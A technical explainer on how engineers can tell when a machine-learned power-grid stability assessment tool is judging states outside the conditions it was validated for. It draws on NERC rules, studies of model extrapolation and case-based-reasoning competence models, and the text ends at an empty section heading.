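# Detecting When a Learned Operating Policy Has Left the Conditions It Was Validated For

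## What is a studied envelope, and how can a case leave it?

An operating policy is a rule for choosing how to run a system in given conditions. Engineers write some policies by hand and obtain others by training a program on stored cases or simulations. They test both kinds before use, but can test only some of the conditions a policy will meet. The *studied envelope* of a policy is the set of conditions for which someone has analysed it and found it acceptable. The policy may still work well outside that set, but no analysis supports using it there.

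The edge of the envelope is hard to see with a learned policy because the policy returns an answer for nearly any input. If it works by finding the most similar stored cases and combining their outcomes, it will always find some, even if they are poor matches. Two groups of researchers have worked on this problem: those in case-based reasoning, the branch of AI concerned with what a store of past cases can support, and statisticians working on conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn comparisons with past cases into guarantees about error. The longest practical experience comes from electric grids, whose operators have relied for decades on states that engineers analysed in advance. For about ten years, North American operators were also subject to a written rule for when they found themselves in a state that nobody had analysed.

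### From operating state to operating limit

An *operating state* is a snapshot of a grid's loads, generator outputs, voltages, line flows and equipment in service. The *switching configuration*, or topology, is the record of which lines and other elements are connected. Control rooms continually rebuild the snapshot from remote measurements, using a program called a state estimator to reconcile readings that disagree.

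A grid that looks healthy in the snapshot may be one fault away from trouble. Operators keep a list of *contingencies*, which are specified faults or losses of equipment that the grid should survive. *Security assessment* means testing a state against that list. *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory standards for grid operation, gives an example. A line carries 500 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of electrical loading), and its highest short-term rating is 950. If a contingency elsewhere would push the loading to 975, operators must act now, even though nothing has failed. If the calculated figure is 925, which the line can carry for 15 minutes, they may wait, provided they have a plan that would bring the loading down in that time. The line carries 500 MVA in both cases,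 so operators can't tell from the current loading alone whether they must act. They have to calculate what the contingency would do, and if it happens they must run the calculation again because the grid is in a new state.

Overloads leave minutes to respond. Loss of synchronism leaves a fraction of a second. The generators on a grid turn in step. During a nearby short circuit a generator cannot send out its power, yet the turbine keeps driving the shaft, so the rotor speeds up and runs ahead of the others. Protective relays sense the fault and open circuit breakers to isolate it. If they do this soon enough, the grid pulls the rotor back. If they are late, the machine falls out of step. The *critical clearing time* is the longest a fault can last before that happens, and a short one means little margin. For a single generator feeding a large grid, and a fault that blocks all of its output,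 the textbook formula is

t = √( 2M(δc − δ0) / P )

where P is the power the turbine supplies, M measures the machine's inertia, δ0 is the rotor's angle ahead of the grid before the fault, and δc is the largest angle at which the breakers can clear the fault and still save the machine. The value of δc follows from an energy balance, the equal-area criterion: the rotor must not gain more energy during the fault than the grid can take back afterwards. Sending more power shortens the time, since P is larger, the rotor starts out further ahead, and the grid has less capacity left to slow it.

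Engineers model the conditions they expect, raise the power transfer along a route until a simulated contingency violates a criterion, and set a limit that keeps operation short of that point. The operator receives this limit as a maximum number of megawatts for the route. According to NERC's *Methods for Establishing IROLs* (2018), a voluntary guideline, engineers generally set limits in offline studies before the day of operation, and newer tools increasingly update them close to real time. Operators study the next day's expected conditions, write plans for any limit they might exceed, reassess the live grid at least every 30 minutes, and carry out the plan when an assessment finds a limit exceeded. ENTSO-E's *Dynamic Security Assessment (DSA)* (2017) describes comparable duties for European transmission operators. Each operator must assess dynamic stability at least once a year. If instability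 would set in before the ordinary limits on flow and voltage are reached, the operator must also reassess its stability limits as soon as possible after a significant change in the grid.

A limit comes from a study, but the operator's screen shows the figure without the assumptions behind it. The definition in force when NERC wrote its paper tied each limit to "a specified system configuration", and the paper corrects readers who thought the standards only required staying under one precomputed megawatt figure.

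### Three kinds of departure

In an invented grid, a 1,000-megawatt (MW) power station feeds a large region over two parallel lines. Engineers have studied the station sending 600 MW with both lines in service and relays that clear a fault in 0.20 seconds. The table applies the formula to that case and three others.

| Situation | Power sent | Lines in service | Fault lasts | Critical clearing time | Station stays in step? |
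|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As studied | 600 MW | 2 | 0.20 s | 0.32 s | Yes |
| New switching configuration | 600 MW | 1 | 0.20 s | 0.23 s | Yes |
| Unfamiliar load | 900 MW | 2 | 0.20 s | 0.19 s | No |
| Same readings, slower protection | 600 MW | 2 | 0.40 s | 0.32 s | No |

(The arithmetic assumes a 60-hertz grid, a rotor that stores five seconds' worth of rated output, a maximum transfer of 1,500 MW over two lines and 1,000 MW over one, and a fault that clears without the loss of a line.)

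In the second row, a maintenance crew has taken a line out of service. The remaining line connects the station to the region less strongly, and the critical clearing time has fallen by more than a quarter. This departure is easy to see in the breaker records, but engineers struggle to study such cases in advance because there are so many configurations. A grid of 50 lines has 1,225 ways to lose two of them and 19,600 ways to lose three, not counting transformers or generators, so engineers study the likely ones.

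In the third row, every breaker is in the position the study assumed, but the load is different. FERC (2020), the online copy of a notice that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued in November 2013, cites a real example from the cascading outage that struck Arizona and southern California on 8 September 2011. The Imperial Irrigation District, one of the utilities involved, had relied on an older study instead of making a new one for that day, and the older study's load and generation did not match the actual conditions. Such departures are a matter of degree. An engineer who has studied 600 MW would probably accept 610 MW without a new simulation, but not 900 MW. No instrument marks where in between the study stops applying, so someone has to choose the boundary, and two competent engineers may choose differently.

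In the last row, a communication channel between relays has failed, so slower backup protection now clears faults. Loads, flows, voltages and breaker positions all match the studied case exactly, but the same fault now has a different outcome. NERC's rewritten definition of next-day analysis lists the status or degradation of protection systems among the inputs, but only if it is "known" (NERC, 2015).

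Slower changes can have the same effect. Small solar and wind plants connect through power electronics and, as ENTSO-E points out, add no inertia. In the formula, halving the inertia constant M cuts the critical clearing time by about 29 percent without changing any power flow. Some of these plants also disconnect when the grid's frequency reaches a set value, such as 50.2 hertz, and control rooms often have to estimate the plants' output because they cannot measure it. Engineers found a departure of this kind after the 1996 outages in western North America, when their standard models failed to reproduce the grid's behavior.

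### The rule for unknown states

The North American rule was requirement R4 of the NERC standard TOP-004-2. It defined an unknown operating state as "any state for which valid operating limits have not been determined". A transmission operator that entered one was in an emergency, even without evidence of an overloaded line or low voltage, and had 30 minutes to get back within "proven reliable power system limits". The operator had to return to conditions that somebody had already analysed, but R4 did not require it to analyse the new state.

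Certrec (2025), a table of standards kept by a compliance firm, lists TOP-004-2 as in force from 22 January 2009 to 31 March 2017, with an earlier version dating from June 2007. In 2007 the Commission directed NERC to make R4 stricter by requiring a return to proven limits as soon as possible, and within 30 minutes at most. In 2013 NERC proposed to drop R4, arguing in its petition that unknown states "cannot exist because valid operating limits have been determined for all facilities" in an operator's territory.

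FERC did not accept this. It counted R4 among three rules that formed "the bedrock core of real-time operating rules and practices", and it distinguished two situations that NERC's argument had merged. In the first, an operator has valid limits but fails to notice that it has crossed one. In the second, the operator is in a state that nobody has analysed, for instance because it has lost the equipment that reports voltages and flows. The Commission's example came from the same day in 2011, when the Lower Colorado office of the Western Area Power Administration, a federal power agency, lost both its state estimator and its real-time contingency analysis and did not ask anyone else to monitor the grid for it.

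Another weakness in NERC's argument is that a stability limit depends on the state of the whole grid, whereas a line's thermal rating stays roughly the same whatever the rest of the grid is doing. In the invented grid, a stability limit that engineers calculated for two lines does not apply when there is only one, even though every piece of equipment keeps its rating.

NERC withdrew the proposal and made a milder case in March 2015. It now argued that some set of limits would always be in service and that operators should obey whichever set that was. Operators would know what state they were in because a new requirement would have them assess the live grid at least every 30 minutes. The Commission approved the package on 19 November 2015. Its order, published in the Federal Register as *Transmission Operations Reliability Standards and Interconnection Reliability Operations and Coordination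 Reliability Standards* (2015), combined eight standards for transmission operators into three. Under NERC's timetable, most of the new requirements would start in the first calendar quarter twelve months after approval, which came to 1 April 2017, the day after R4 lapsed.

The version in force when Certrec updated its table in October 2025 is TOP-001-6, which took effect in April 2024. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations*, as the standard is titled, a transmission operator must:

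- ensure that someone performs a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes;
- start its plan when monitoring or an assessment finds a limit exceeded;
- stay outside the most serious limits, those that guard against instability and cascading outages, for no longer than the time allowed for each;
- notify its regional coordinator and affected neighbours when its monitoring or assessment tools fail for 30 minutes or more.

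None of the standard's requirements mentions an unknown state.

Regular assessment provides much of the protection that R4 did, and in one respect it is better. A full assessment turns an unstudied state into a studied one within half an hour, whereas R4 only required the operator to return to proven limits. Regular assessment gives weaker protection for stability. NERC allows operators to judge stability from limits set beforehand or from other offline analysis, so an operator can meet the half-hourly duty by comparing the current flow with a limit from a study that assumed a different grid. Protection is also weaker when the assessment tools fail. An operator in the position of the Lower Colorado office would now break the 30-minute duty and have to report the failure, but nothing in the standard requires it to return to proven limits. And an assessment that runs on a wrong model, as in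 the last row of the table, will repeat the same wrong answer every half hour.

### Unfamiliar, unsafe and wrongly predicted

R4 treated an unfamiliar state as dangerous. That is a reasonable precaution, but whether a state is unfamiliar, whether it is dangerous, and whether the tool's answer is correct are three separate questions.

A case can be outside the envelope, insecure, or wrongly assessed, and each problem can occur without the others. The station sending 600 MW over one line is outside the envelope but would survive the fault. NERC's line, which faces a jump to 975 MVA, is insecure, but it could belong to a grid that engineers have studied exhaustively, and a good tool would report its state correctly. A learned assessment tool, which estimates a simulation's result from earlier results, could be wrong about a familiar, safe state, for example by giving a critical clearing time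 of 0.18 seconds for the original two-line case. If the same tool, trained on cases near 600 MW, gave 0.30 seconds for the station at 900 MW, all three problems would occur at once.

Test results showing that a tool is accurate on familiar states give a buyer little evidence about whether it will notice an unfamiliar one. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the case was inside the envelope. For example, a tool that called the one-line case stable would be right, even though no study covered that case.

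A *miss* is an outside case that the system treats as studied. A *false alarm* is a studied case that it flags as outside. (Papers on grid security often use "miss" for an insecure state that a tool classifies as secure, which is a different error.) Some misses do far more harm than others. Missing the one-line case does no harm on the day, but missing the 900 MW case means losing the station at the first bad fault. False alarms take up operators' time and, after enough of them, make operators less attentive. At one assessment every 30 minutes, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of studied states produces two or three false alarms a day.

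A system that judges a case to be outside the studied envelope can decline to answer (*abstention*) or send the case to a full simulation or a person (*referral*). Abstention alone leaves the operator running a live grid without advice. Referral helps only if the answer arrives before the operator has to act, and a detailed stability study may take too long. R4 had a fallback for that situation, because an operator can return to proven limits without waiting to learn whether the new state is dangerous.

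## How do learned tools judge a new grid state from analysed ones?

Simulation is the reference method for finding out whether a grid would survive a fault, but it is slow. Bugaje, Cremer and Strbac (2023), in *Split-based sequential sampling for realtime security assessment*, report that a single assessment of a large system can take up to 56 seconds, and an operator would need several thousand of them. At that speed, one computer would take almost two days to run 3,000, but the next real-time assessment is due within 30 minutes. With learned tools, engineers do most of this work in advance. They simulate many states, fit a program to the results, and use it to estimate what a simulation of the live state would show.

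The approach is decades old. Wehenkel (1998), in *Artificial Intelligence Methods for Voltage Stability Assessment*, described it for power engineers. Software drew scenarios at random, simulated them in parallel and passed several thousand results to a learning program. Each scenario combined an operating point, a disturbance and assumptions about how the equipment behaves. The models have changed a great deal since, but the pipeline is much the same.

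### From a sampled state to a stored answer

*A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (Cremer and Strbac, 2019) divides the offline work into four steps: build a database, pre-process it, train a model, then validate and update the model. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent database in enough detail to follow.

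They began with the New England 39-bus grid, a standard test model with 10 generators and 34 lines. A bus is a point where lines, generators and loads connect. To create operating states, they drew a factor for the overall load from a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. They then varied the setting of each generator and load separately, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They discarded any state that was unstable before a fault, which left 21,783. They simulated up to 59 short circuits in each remaining state, which gave 1,044,797 combinations of state and fault.

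Each combination is labelled with its critical clearing time, which is found by bisection. The search simulates a fault of middling length, then a longer one if the generators stay in step or a shorter one if they don't, and keeps halving the interval. Narrowing the starting range of 0.06 to 2.00 seconds down to a step of 0.01 seconds takes eight halvings, so the archive represents roughly eight million simulated faults.

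The labels depend on two assumptions. Each simulation ended at most four seconds after the fault began, on the assumption that any loss of step would appear by then. If the generators would have lost step later, the archive records the case as stable and gives it too long a clearing time. Bisection also assumes that a grid which survives a long fault would survive every shorter one, and the team did not test this.

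Before training, engineers choose and scale the measurements the model will use. They also have to deal with imbalanced data, because grids are reliable and most recorded states are secure. According to Cremer and Strbac, one common remedy is to create extra insecure cases from existing ones without simulating them. These cases may help a model find the boundary between secure and insecure states, but they don't extend the studied envelope, because nobody has analysed them.

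Learned tools are validated on cases held back from training. These normally come from the same database as the training cases, so the measured accuracy applies to states like those the engineers sampled. An average over all cases can also hide the more harmful errors. Cremer and Strbac stress that calling an insecure state secure is much worse than calling a secure state insecure, and they adjust their predictions to reflect how harmful each error is.

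In the control room, the tool takes the current grid state in the same format as the stored states, usually with an assumed fault location. It returns a class (secure or insecure) or a clearing time without running a simulation.

### How sampling sets the envelope

An engineer who sets a limit by hand chooses which conditions to study. For a learned tool, that choice is made in the sampling plan, where it is easier to overlook.

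In the New England archive, every line is in service in all 21,783 states, so its million records contain no information about faults that occur while a line is already out for maintenance. The archive also lacks some less obvious states, such as one in which total load is normal but one generator runs at half its usual output. The separate factors vary so little that this state lies five standard deviations from the centre. Random draws would almost never produce it, but a boiler breakdown on a real grid could.

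Power grids have too many possible states for anyone to sample them all. In *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems*, Thams, Venzke and colleagues (2018) calculated that a 14-bus test grid with five generators has about 2.5 million states for a single pattern of load, if the generators' outputs vary in steps of 1 MW. On a 162-bus grid the figure is 7 × 10²⁹. Both counts assume one switching configuration.

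Most of these states would also add little information. On the 14-bus grid, the team counted a state as secure if its damping ratio, which measures how quickly oscillations die away, was at least 3 percent. Only 1,457 states, or 0.06 percent of the total, had a ratio between 2.75 and 3.25 percent. Once engineers know the states in this band, they can classify the rest by which side of it they are on.

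On a larger grid, nobody knows in advance where the band is. The algorithm Thams and colleagues developed spreads starting points evenly over the possible states and discards regions where a simplified version of the grid equations proves that no workable power flow exists. From each remaining point, it takes what they call a directed walk towards the boundary, following the direction in which damping changes fastest and adjusting the length of each step to the remaining distance. The method needed less than a tenth of the time that earlier methods took to reach similar results.

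An archive built this way has many states near the boundary and few elsewhere. A very secure state may have no close neighbours in it, so a tool that measured familiarity by distance alone would flag that state even though its security is hardly in doubt. A model trained on the archive will probably make the more dangerous error of classifying insecure states as secure if they lie in a pocket that none of the walks reached.

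Bugaje and colleagues make the related criticism that sampling near the boundary neglects rare, extreme states, as does sampling from historical records, which mostly show a grid running normally. Sampling evenly over all feasible states would include the extremes, but on a large grid it requires a huge number of simulations, most of which give the model little new information.

Their own method is meant to make even sampling computationally feasible. It finds wide gaps between the values already sampled, targets one, and solves an optimisation problem to find a nearby state that respects the grid's physical limits. On a 68-bus grid, the convex hull of the resulting samples had 37.5 percent more volume than that of random samples. The convex hull is the shape a tight skin would make if stretched around all the samples. Its volume is useful for comparing databases, but the hull is a generous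 definition of an envelope, since a state can be inside it and still be far from every sample.

They also object to the common shortcut of generating operating states with a program that finds the cheapest way to meet the load. The cheapest dispatches are a small part of what is feasible, and a grid may well be running differently when a fault occurs.

### Three kinds of model and a distant case

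Wehenkel recommended decision trees for rules that people can read, neural networks for accuracy, and nearest-neighbour methods for reasoning from similar cases. All three are still in use, and they behave differently when a new grid state is far from the analysed ones.

A *decision tree* is a sequence of yes-or-no questions learned from data. Wehenkel's teaching example used 5,000 states of a system with one large generator, with outputs between 700 and 1,300 MW and varying amounts of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage. A state counted as secure if its critical clearing time was above 155 milliseconds, and 3,510 states qualified. The learning program tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates secure states from insecure ones, then repeats the search within each group. With 3,000 training states, it made its first split at 1,096.2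 MW.

A simpler tree on the same slides has three rules. The state is secure below 950 MW. Above 950 MW, it is secure if reactive output is positive and insecure if it is negative. An engineer can check these rules quickly, but the rule for high output and positive reactive power has no upper limit. It would classify the generator as secure at 1,600 MW, 300 MW beyond anything in the database. Methods that combine many trees, such as random forests and gradient boosting, have the same weakness because their outputs stay constant beyond the outermost threshold.

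A *fitted regressor*, such as a neural network, learns a function that passes near the training cases. Outside them, the function's shape depends on the regressor's design and training. A network made of piecewise-linear units eventually continues in a straight line, which is a good estimate only if the grid's own response is close to a straight line in the same direction.

*Retrieval* keeps the cases and compares the query with them directly. Cerar and colleagues first discard every stored state whose switching configuration differs from the query's. From the rest they take up to 100 of the nearest states, measured over all the scaled electrical quantities, and group the outcomes by fault location and by the generator that would lose step first. Within a group, a stored case at distance dᵢ with outcome yᵢ receives the weight

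wᵢ = exp(−a·dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−a·dⱼ)

and the estimate is the weighted mean

y = Σᵢ wᵢ·yᵢ

The constant a sets how quickly influence falls with distance, and the team used a = 1. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one.

The invented power station from the previous section shows how the three compare. Suppose that engineers have stored three cases with both lines in service: 500, 600 and 700 MW, with critical clearing times of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.27 seconds. The table gives each model's answer to two new cases. (The tree splits halfway between stored cases, a straight line stands in for the regressor, and 100 MW counts as a distance of one. None of the models has line status as an input.)

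| New case | True clearing time | Tree | Straight line | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW, both lines | 0.19 s | 0.27 s | 0.16 s | 0.29 s |
| 600 MW, one line | 0.23 s | 0.32 s | 0.32 s | 0.32 s |

At 900 MW, a fault that lasts 0.20 seconds throws the station out of step, but the tree and the weighted mean both show a comfortable margin. An average of stored outcomes can't be lower than the smallest of them, so neither model can return a time below 0.27 seconds. The straight line happens to err on the cautious side because the true curve flattens as power rises. If the curve had steepened, the line would have overestimated the time.

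In the one-line case, all three models are wrong by the same amount. Adding line status as an input would not be enough to correct them, because every stored case has both lines in service. The filter that Cerar and colleagues use would help here, because their tool gives no answer when no stored state has the same configuration. They also measured how often this happens on the real Slovenian grid. The filter would not help in the 900 MW case. The tool has no distance limit, so it answers any query that matches a stored state's configuration, however far apart the two states are. The regressors they tested for comparison always give an answer.

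The formula's estimate also doesn't show how far the new state is from the analysed ones. If every distance grows by 10, every exponential term shrinks by a factor of about 22,000. This factor cancels in the division, so the weights and the estimate stay the same. The sum before division shrinks by the same factor, so a tool that keeps this sum has at least some measure of distance.

### Accuracy outside the training cases

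These properties of the methods don't show how large the errors are in practice. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 held back some kinds of case for testing.

Arowolo, Stiasny and Cremer (2025), in *Exploring extrapolation of machine learning models for power system time domain simulation*, trained neural networks to predict how a 9-bus grid responds in the two seconds after a disturbance. In one experiment, the disturbance was a change in the power each generator supplies. The networks were trained on changes of up to 50 percent in either direction, then tested on reductions of 50 to 70 percent. The worst error in rotor angle rose from 0.03 within the training range to 0.15 outside it, but the predicted curves still followed the true ones fairly well.

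In another experiment, the team trained a network on the loss of any one of four lines and tested it on two others. The worst error in rotor angle rose from 0.01 to 4.14, in the same units. This network therefore had the smallest error of any network on familiar cases but by far the largest on unfamiliar ones.

Arowolo and colleagues suggest that networks of this type extrapolate in a straight line, which is too simple to capture the varied responses to different line losses. This explains the problem only partly, since their network used sine-shaped units, which need not continue in a straight line. A simpler reason may be that line losses have no natural order. Line 8 doesn't lie just past line 7 in any electrical sense, the way a 60 percent reduction in power lies just past a 50 percent reduction.

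The Delft result for changes in power is also weaker evidence than it appears. The grid stayed stable in every case, and the outside cases all involved less power, which usually makes it easier for generators to stay in step. The study doesn't show what would happen under heavier loads, where a mistake would do the most harm.

Training the networks further on 100 cases of the new kind cut the error by two orders of magnitude for line losses, but made the results slightly worse for changes in power. This extra training takes only 46 seconds, but engineers have to know which new configuration is coming, in which case they could have included it in the original training set.

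Shen, Zhen and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *LLaTSA*. Their tool adapts a pretrained language model to predict generator movements after a fault from a short written description of the grid and the fault and the first measurements of the grid's response. They trained it on three test grids with one or two elements lost at a time and renewables supplying up to 30 percent. They then tested it with three losses at a time, with 40 percent renewables, and on a 118-bus grid left out of training. Balanced accuracy, in the table below, is the average of the share of unstable cases and the share of stable cases that the tool correctly identifies.

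| Test cases | Mean trajectory error | Unstable cases identified | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New states within the training range | 0.20 | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Three elements lost at once | 0.94 | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| 40 percent renewables | 0.81 | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| New 118-bus grid, after further training on 20% of its data | 0.58 | 72.8% | 75.1% |
| New 118-bus grid, after further training on all of its data | 0.41 | 93.7% | 94.8% |

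With three losses or more renewables, the tool's curves became four to five times less accurate, yet its verdicts barely changed. A verdict depends only on whether the generators swing apart by more than a set angle, so an inaccurate curve can still give the correct verdict. On the new grid, the curves were more accurate than in those two tests, but the tool missed more than a quarter of the unstable cases even after training on a fifth of the new grid's data. An older method that Shen and colleagues used for comparison had much larger curve errors on that grid but better verdicts, with a balanced accuracy of 79.4 percent. Curve accuracy is therefore weak evidence of verdict accuracy when the grid or its conditions change.

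Two features of the design probably made the successful tests easier. The team set generator outputs with a least-cost program in both training and testing, a shortcut that Bugaje and colleagues criticise, so the test states were unfamiliar in only one respect. The tool also runs after the fault, using about 1.3 seconds of measurements that already reflect the altered grid. A tool that must judge a state before any fault does not have those measurements.

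In *A Unified Power-Grid Representation for Reuse Across Network Structures and Computational Tasks*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest drop in accuracy. They trained one network, the encoder, to describe any grid in a common numerical format, then froze it and trained separate, smaller models to perform particular tasks using its descriptions. One of these, the stability model, learned from 23,250 simulated faults on a 118-bus grid and a 36-bus grid. On new operating states of the 118-bus grid, its accuracy was 0.929 and it identified 97.5 percent of the unstable events. On the 39-bus New England grid, from which it had received no stability labels, its accuracy was 0.678, though it identified every unstable event.

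If perfect recall here means that the model missed no unstable event, then every error was a false alarm, a stable event that the model called unstable. The New England test had 10,500 events, so an accuracy of 0.678 would mean about 3,400 false alarms.

The share of stable events that the model got wrong depends on how many events were stable. If 61 percent of the New England events were unstable, as in the tests on the two familiar grids, the model raised a false alarm on about 83 percent of the stable ones. If about 68 percent were unstable, it raised a false alarm on every stable event, and always answering "unstable" would have scored the same. Huang and colleagues attribute the model's perfect recall to a "near-uniform tendency to predict instability" on the New England grid.

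Such a model would be of little use in a control room, where most states are secure and almost every alarm would be false. It failed even though its encoder had already learned the grid's structure by training on New England operating states, so only the fault outcomes were new. Its bias towards caution is specific to this model and this grid, since the station at 900 MW shows that a model can also fail in the other direction.

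### When models extrapolate well

The same frozen encoder did far better at power-flow calculation, which means working out the voltages and angles across a grid from its loads and generator settings. Huang and colleagues trained the encoder on grids of up to 270 buses and tested the power-flow model on a 70,000-bus grid that had not been used to train either model. The average error in voltage angle was 0.108 degrees.

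Most of that accuracy came from physics-based corrections. The model makes a first estimate, then corrects it four times with a standard numerical step that uses the grid's actual electrical properties. Without these corrections, the average error on the 70,000-bus grid was 13.8 degrees. The power-flow equations hold on any grid, so a model that applies them to the new grid's own data has less to extrapolate. An operator can also check a power-flow answer by substituting it into the equations, but a comparable check on a stability verdict requires running the simulation that the tool was meant to avoid.

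On a 25,000-bus grid, however, opening one or two lines left the average error unchanged at 0.0038 degrees, but the largest error rose from 0.072 to 28.4 degrees. The large errors came from a handful of test cases in which the open line left one to three buses only weakly connected to the rest of the grid. An operator who looked only at the average would miss these cases.

The example also suggests caution about tests that open lines at random, because a random line on a very large grid is nearly always far from whatever the model is assessing. Huang and colleagues studied a separate task, correcting voltages that were too high or too low, and found that random line losses usually did not change the model's success rate because the lost lines were electrically remote from the problem. On a 3,120-bus grid, though, six of the test cases shared a lost line that did matter, and the success rate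 fell from 100 to 80 percent.

Together, the studies support extrapolation in fairly narrow circumstances. It works best when the quantity varies smoothly, when the new case is only slightly outside the range already covered, or when the tool can use equations or measurements from the new grid. An unfamiliar switching configuration often meets none of these conditions.

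## How can a system measure the support its stored cases give?

A weighted mean of stored outcomes doesn't show how far the stored cases are from the current one, so an operator also needs a *support measure*, a number that describes how much evidence is behind an answer, how near that evidence is, or how consistent it is. Such measures rely on the founding assumption of case-based reasoning that similar problems have similar solutions.

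### Do similar states have similar outcomes?

Engineers can test the assumption on their own archive. Cerar and colleagues tested it on the simulated New England archive and on one with seven months of operating states from the Slovenian grid. They sampled 300 states from each. For each sampled state, they took one simulated fault and collected the other stored states in which a fault at the same place made the same generator lose step first. They then measured the distance between the states in each pair and the difference between their clearing times.

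Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two figures rise together. Here it would be 1 if the more distant state always had the more different outcome, and about 0 if distance made no difference. It was 0.837 on the New England archive and 0.141 on the Slovenian one. Picking the 100 nearest states instead of 100 random ones cut the average difference in clearing time by 84 percent on the New England archive and by 25 percent on the Slovenian one.

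The Slovenian team's distance measure may explain part of the gap. It adds up differences over 12,524 columns of data, most of them scaled to count equally, so a voltage at a remote substation in a neighbouring country matters as much as the output of the generator next to the fault. Cerar and colleagues suggest that a distance learned from the outcomes could do better. Nearness could still be useful despite the low correlation, because the correlation covers all pairs and the closest states could agree well without raising it much.

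### Which problems can an archive solve?

In case-based reasoning, a system's *competence* is the range of problems it can solve. The idea arose because large archives take a long time to search. *Remembering To Forget* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) proposed a way to delete cases while preserving competence. *Modelling the competence of case-bases* (Smyth and McKenna, 1998) then offered a model of how competence depends on individual cases, some of which are critical and others largely redundant.

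The model starts from the *coverage set* of a case c, which contains every target problem t that the case can solve:

Coverage(c) = { t ∈ T : Solves(c, t) }

T is the set of all problems the system will face. A stored case c solves a problem if the system would retrieve c for it and could adapt c's answer to fit. For a clearing time, an engineer would have to choose a tolerance, such as an error of no more than 0.02 seconds. A problem's *reachability set* is the set of all stored cases that can solve it. If this set is empty, the problem is outside the archive's competence.

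Coverage sets overlap, so the competence of an archive is less than the sum of its parts. Cases whose sets overlap, directly or through a chain of others, form a *competence group*. Leake and Wilson (2011), in *How Many Cases Do You Need?*, give the model's formula for a group G of |G| cases:

GroupCoverage(G) = 1 + |G| · (1 − GroupDensity(G))

A group's density is the average similarity between its members. A group of ten near-copies with an average similarity of 0.95 scores 1.5, while a group of ten well-spaced cases with an average of 0.20 scores 9. The archive's score is the sum of its groups' scores.

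Nobody can list the problems in T in advance, so Smyth and McKenna assumed that the archive is a representative sample of them and counted how many stored cases each case can solve. They argued that if the assumption failed, case-based reasoning would be the wrong method for the task anyway. The assumption is reasonable for deciding which cases to delete, but it doesn't help an operator who suspects that today's state is unlike the archive. The New England states all have every line in service, so an estimate that used them to represent future states could be close to perfect and still contain no information about a grid with a line out.

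Leake and Wilson compared this approach with two others on four public datasets. As they added cases, the representativeness score kept rising almost linearly even after the system's real accuracy had levelled off. Leave-one-out testing, which removes each case in turn and checks whether the rest can solve it, followed the real accuracy much better. But it also depends on the archive being representative, because it tests only stored cases.

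Leake and Wilson proposed a Monte Carlo method that draws problems evenly from the whole problem space and counts how many are within a set distance of a stored case. The sampled problems don't need known answers, so the method can test regions where the archive has no cases. With only 50 samples, it followed real accuracy closely on two datasets after an initial lag, but leave-one-out testing did better on the other two. Leake and Wilson also used each method to predict how large an archive must be to approach its best accuracy. With 120 cases stored, the Monte Carlo prediction was off by 2 percent of the final archive size on a particle-physics dataset, compared with 27 percent for leave-one-out testing. On a dataset about cars, the Monte Carlo error was 18 percent and the leave-one-out error was 15 percent.

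A Monte Carlo estimate depends on what the engineer includes in the problem space. A grid of 50 lines has 1,276 switching configurations with at most two lines out. If a tool requires an exact configuration match, an archive recorded with every line in service covers only one of them, or less than 0.1 percent. But the grid probably spends much of its time in that configuration, so the figure is too low as a forecast of daily performance. Leake and Wilson suggest sampling likely problems more often and attaching costs to the important ones, but they did not test either idea. Leake and a different Wilson had already warned in *Remembering Why to Remember* (2000) that competence can predict performance poorly when some problems occur much more often than others.

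Some gaps in an archive are harmless. In the lecture notes *Case-Based Reasoning 6*, Watson distinguishes gaps where cases are missing from gaps where the rules of the domain make any case impossible. On a power grid, the second kind includes combinations of load and generation for which no workable power flow exists. Unless the engineer removes these combinations first, an estimate based on an even sample will count them as uncovered and understate the archive's coverage.

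### Can competence reveal a change?

*Detecting Change via Competence Model*, by Lu, Zhang and Lu, uses the same sets to decide whether a new batch of cases follows the pattern of the old ones. Its example is milk left out of the fridge. The stored cases are milk that was still good after 4 and 7 hours and milk that had gone bad after 12, 16, 19 and 21. Two cases can solve each other if they are within five hours of each other and have the same outcome. The new batch is milk that was good after 8 and 15 hours and bad after 17.

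The 15-hour case is informative because every stored case within five hours of it had a bad outcome, so none can be used to solve it. A distance measure would still rate it as familiar, because one of those stored cases is only an hour away.

To turn this into a test, the method combines the coverage set and reachability set of each case into a *related set*. Each case in a sample divides one unit of weight equally among the related sets that contain it, and averaging over the sample gives every related set a share. The distance between two samples is then

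d(S₁, S₂) = 2 · max | S₁(A) − S₂(A) |

where A ranges over all collections of related sets, and S(A) is the total share that a sample gives to A. The system draws many pairs of random samples from the old archive and takes the largest distance between them as its threshold. If the new batch is further away than that, the system reports a change. The collection A that produced the largest gap also shows where the change is.

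Lu and colleagues ran the test on artificial data in which they knew when the pattern had changed.

| Change in the data | Cases per sample | Missed changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, clean data | 500 | 0.00% | 0.73% |
| Sudden, overlapping classes | 500 | 0.50% | 0.80% |
| Sudden, overlapping classes | 100 | 56.59% | 0.97% |
| Sudden, a circle that moves and grows | 100 | 20.05% | 10.43% |
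| The same circle, changing gradually: first 100 cases | 100 | 77.32% | 10.74% |
| The same circle, just after the change is complete | 100 | 38.43% | 9.96% |

(The first three rows set the threshold from 100 pairs of samples and the last three from 10, which is why the last three have more false alarms.)

The method gives good results only with large samples. A grid that stores one state an hour would take about four days to collect 100 states and three weeks to collect 500. Someone would also have to simulate the new states first, because the method requires their outcomes. It could suit slow changes, such as the growth of solar generation, but it is no use for deciding whether the current state is familiar.

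### Support for a single answer

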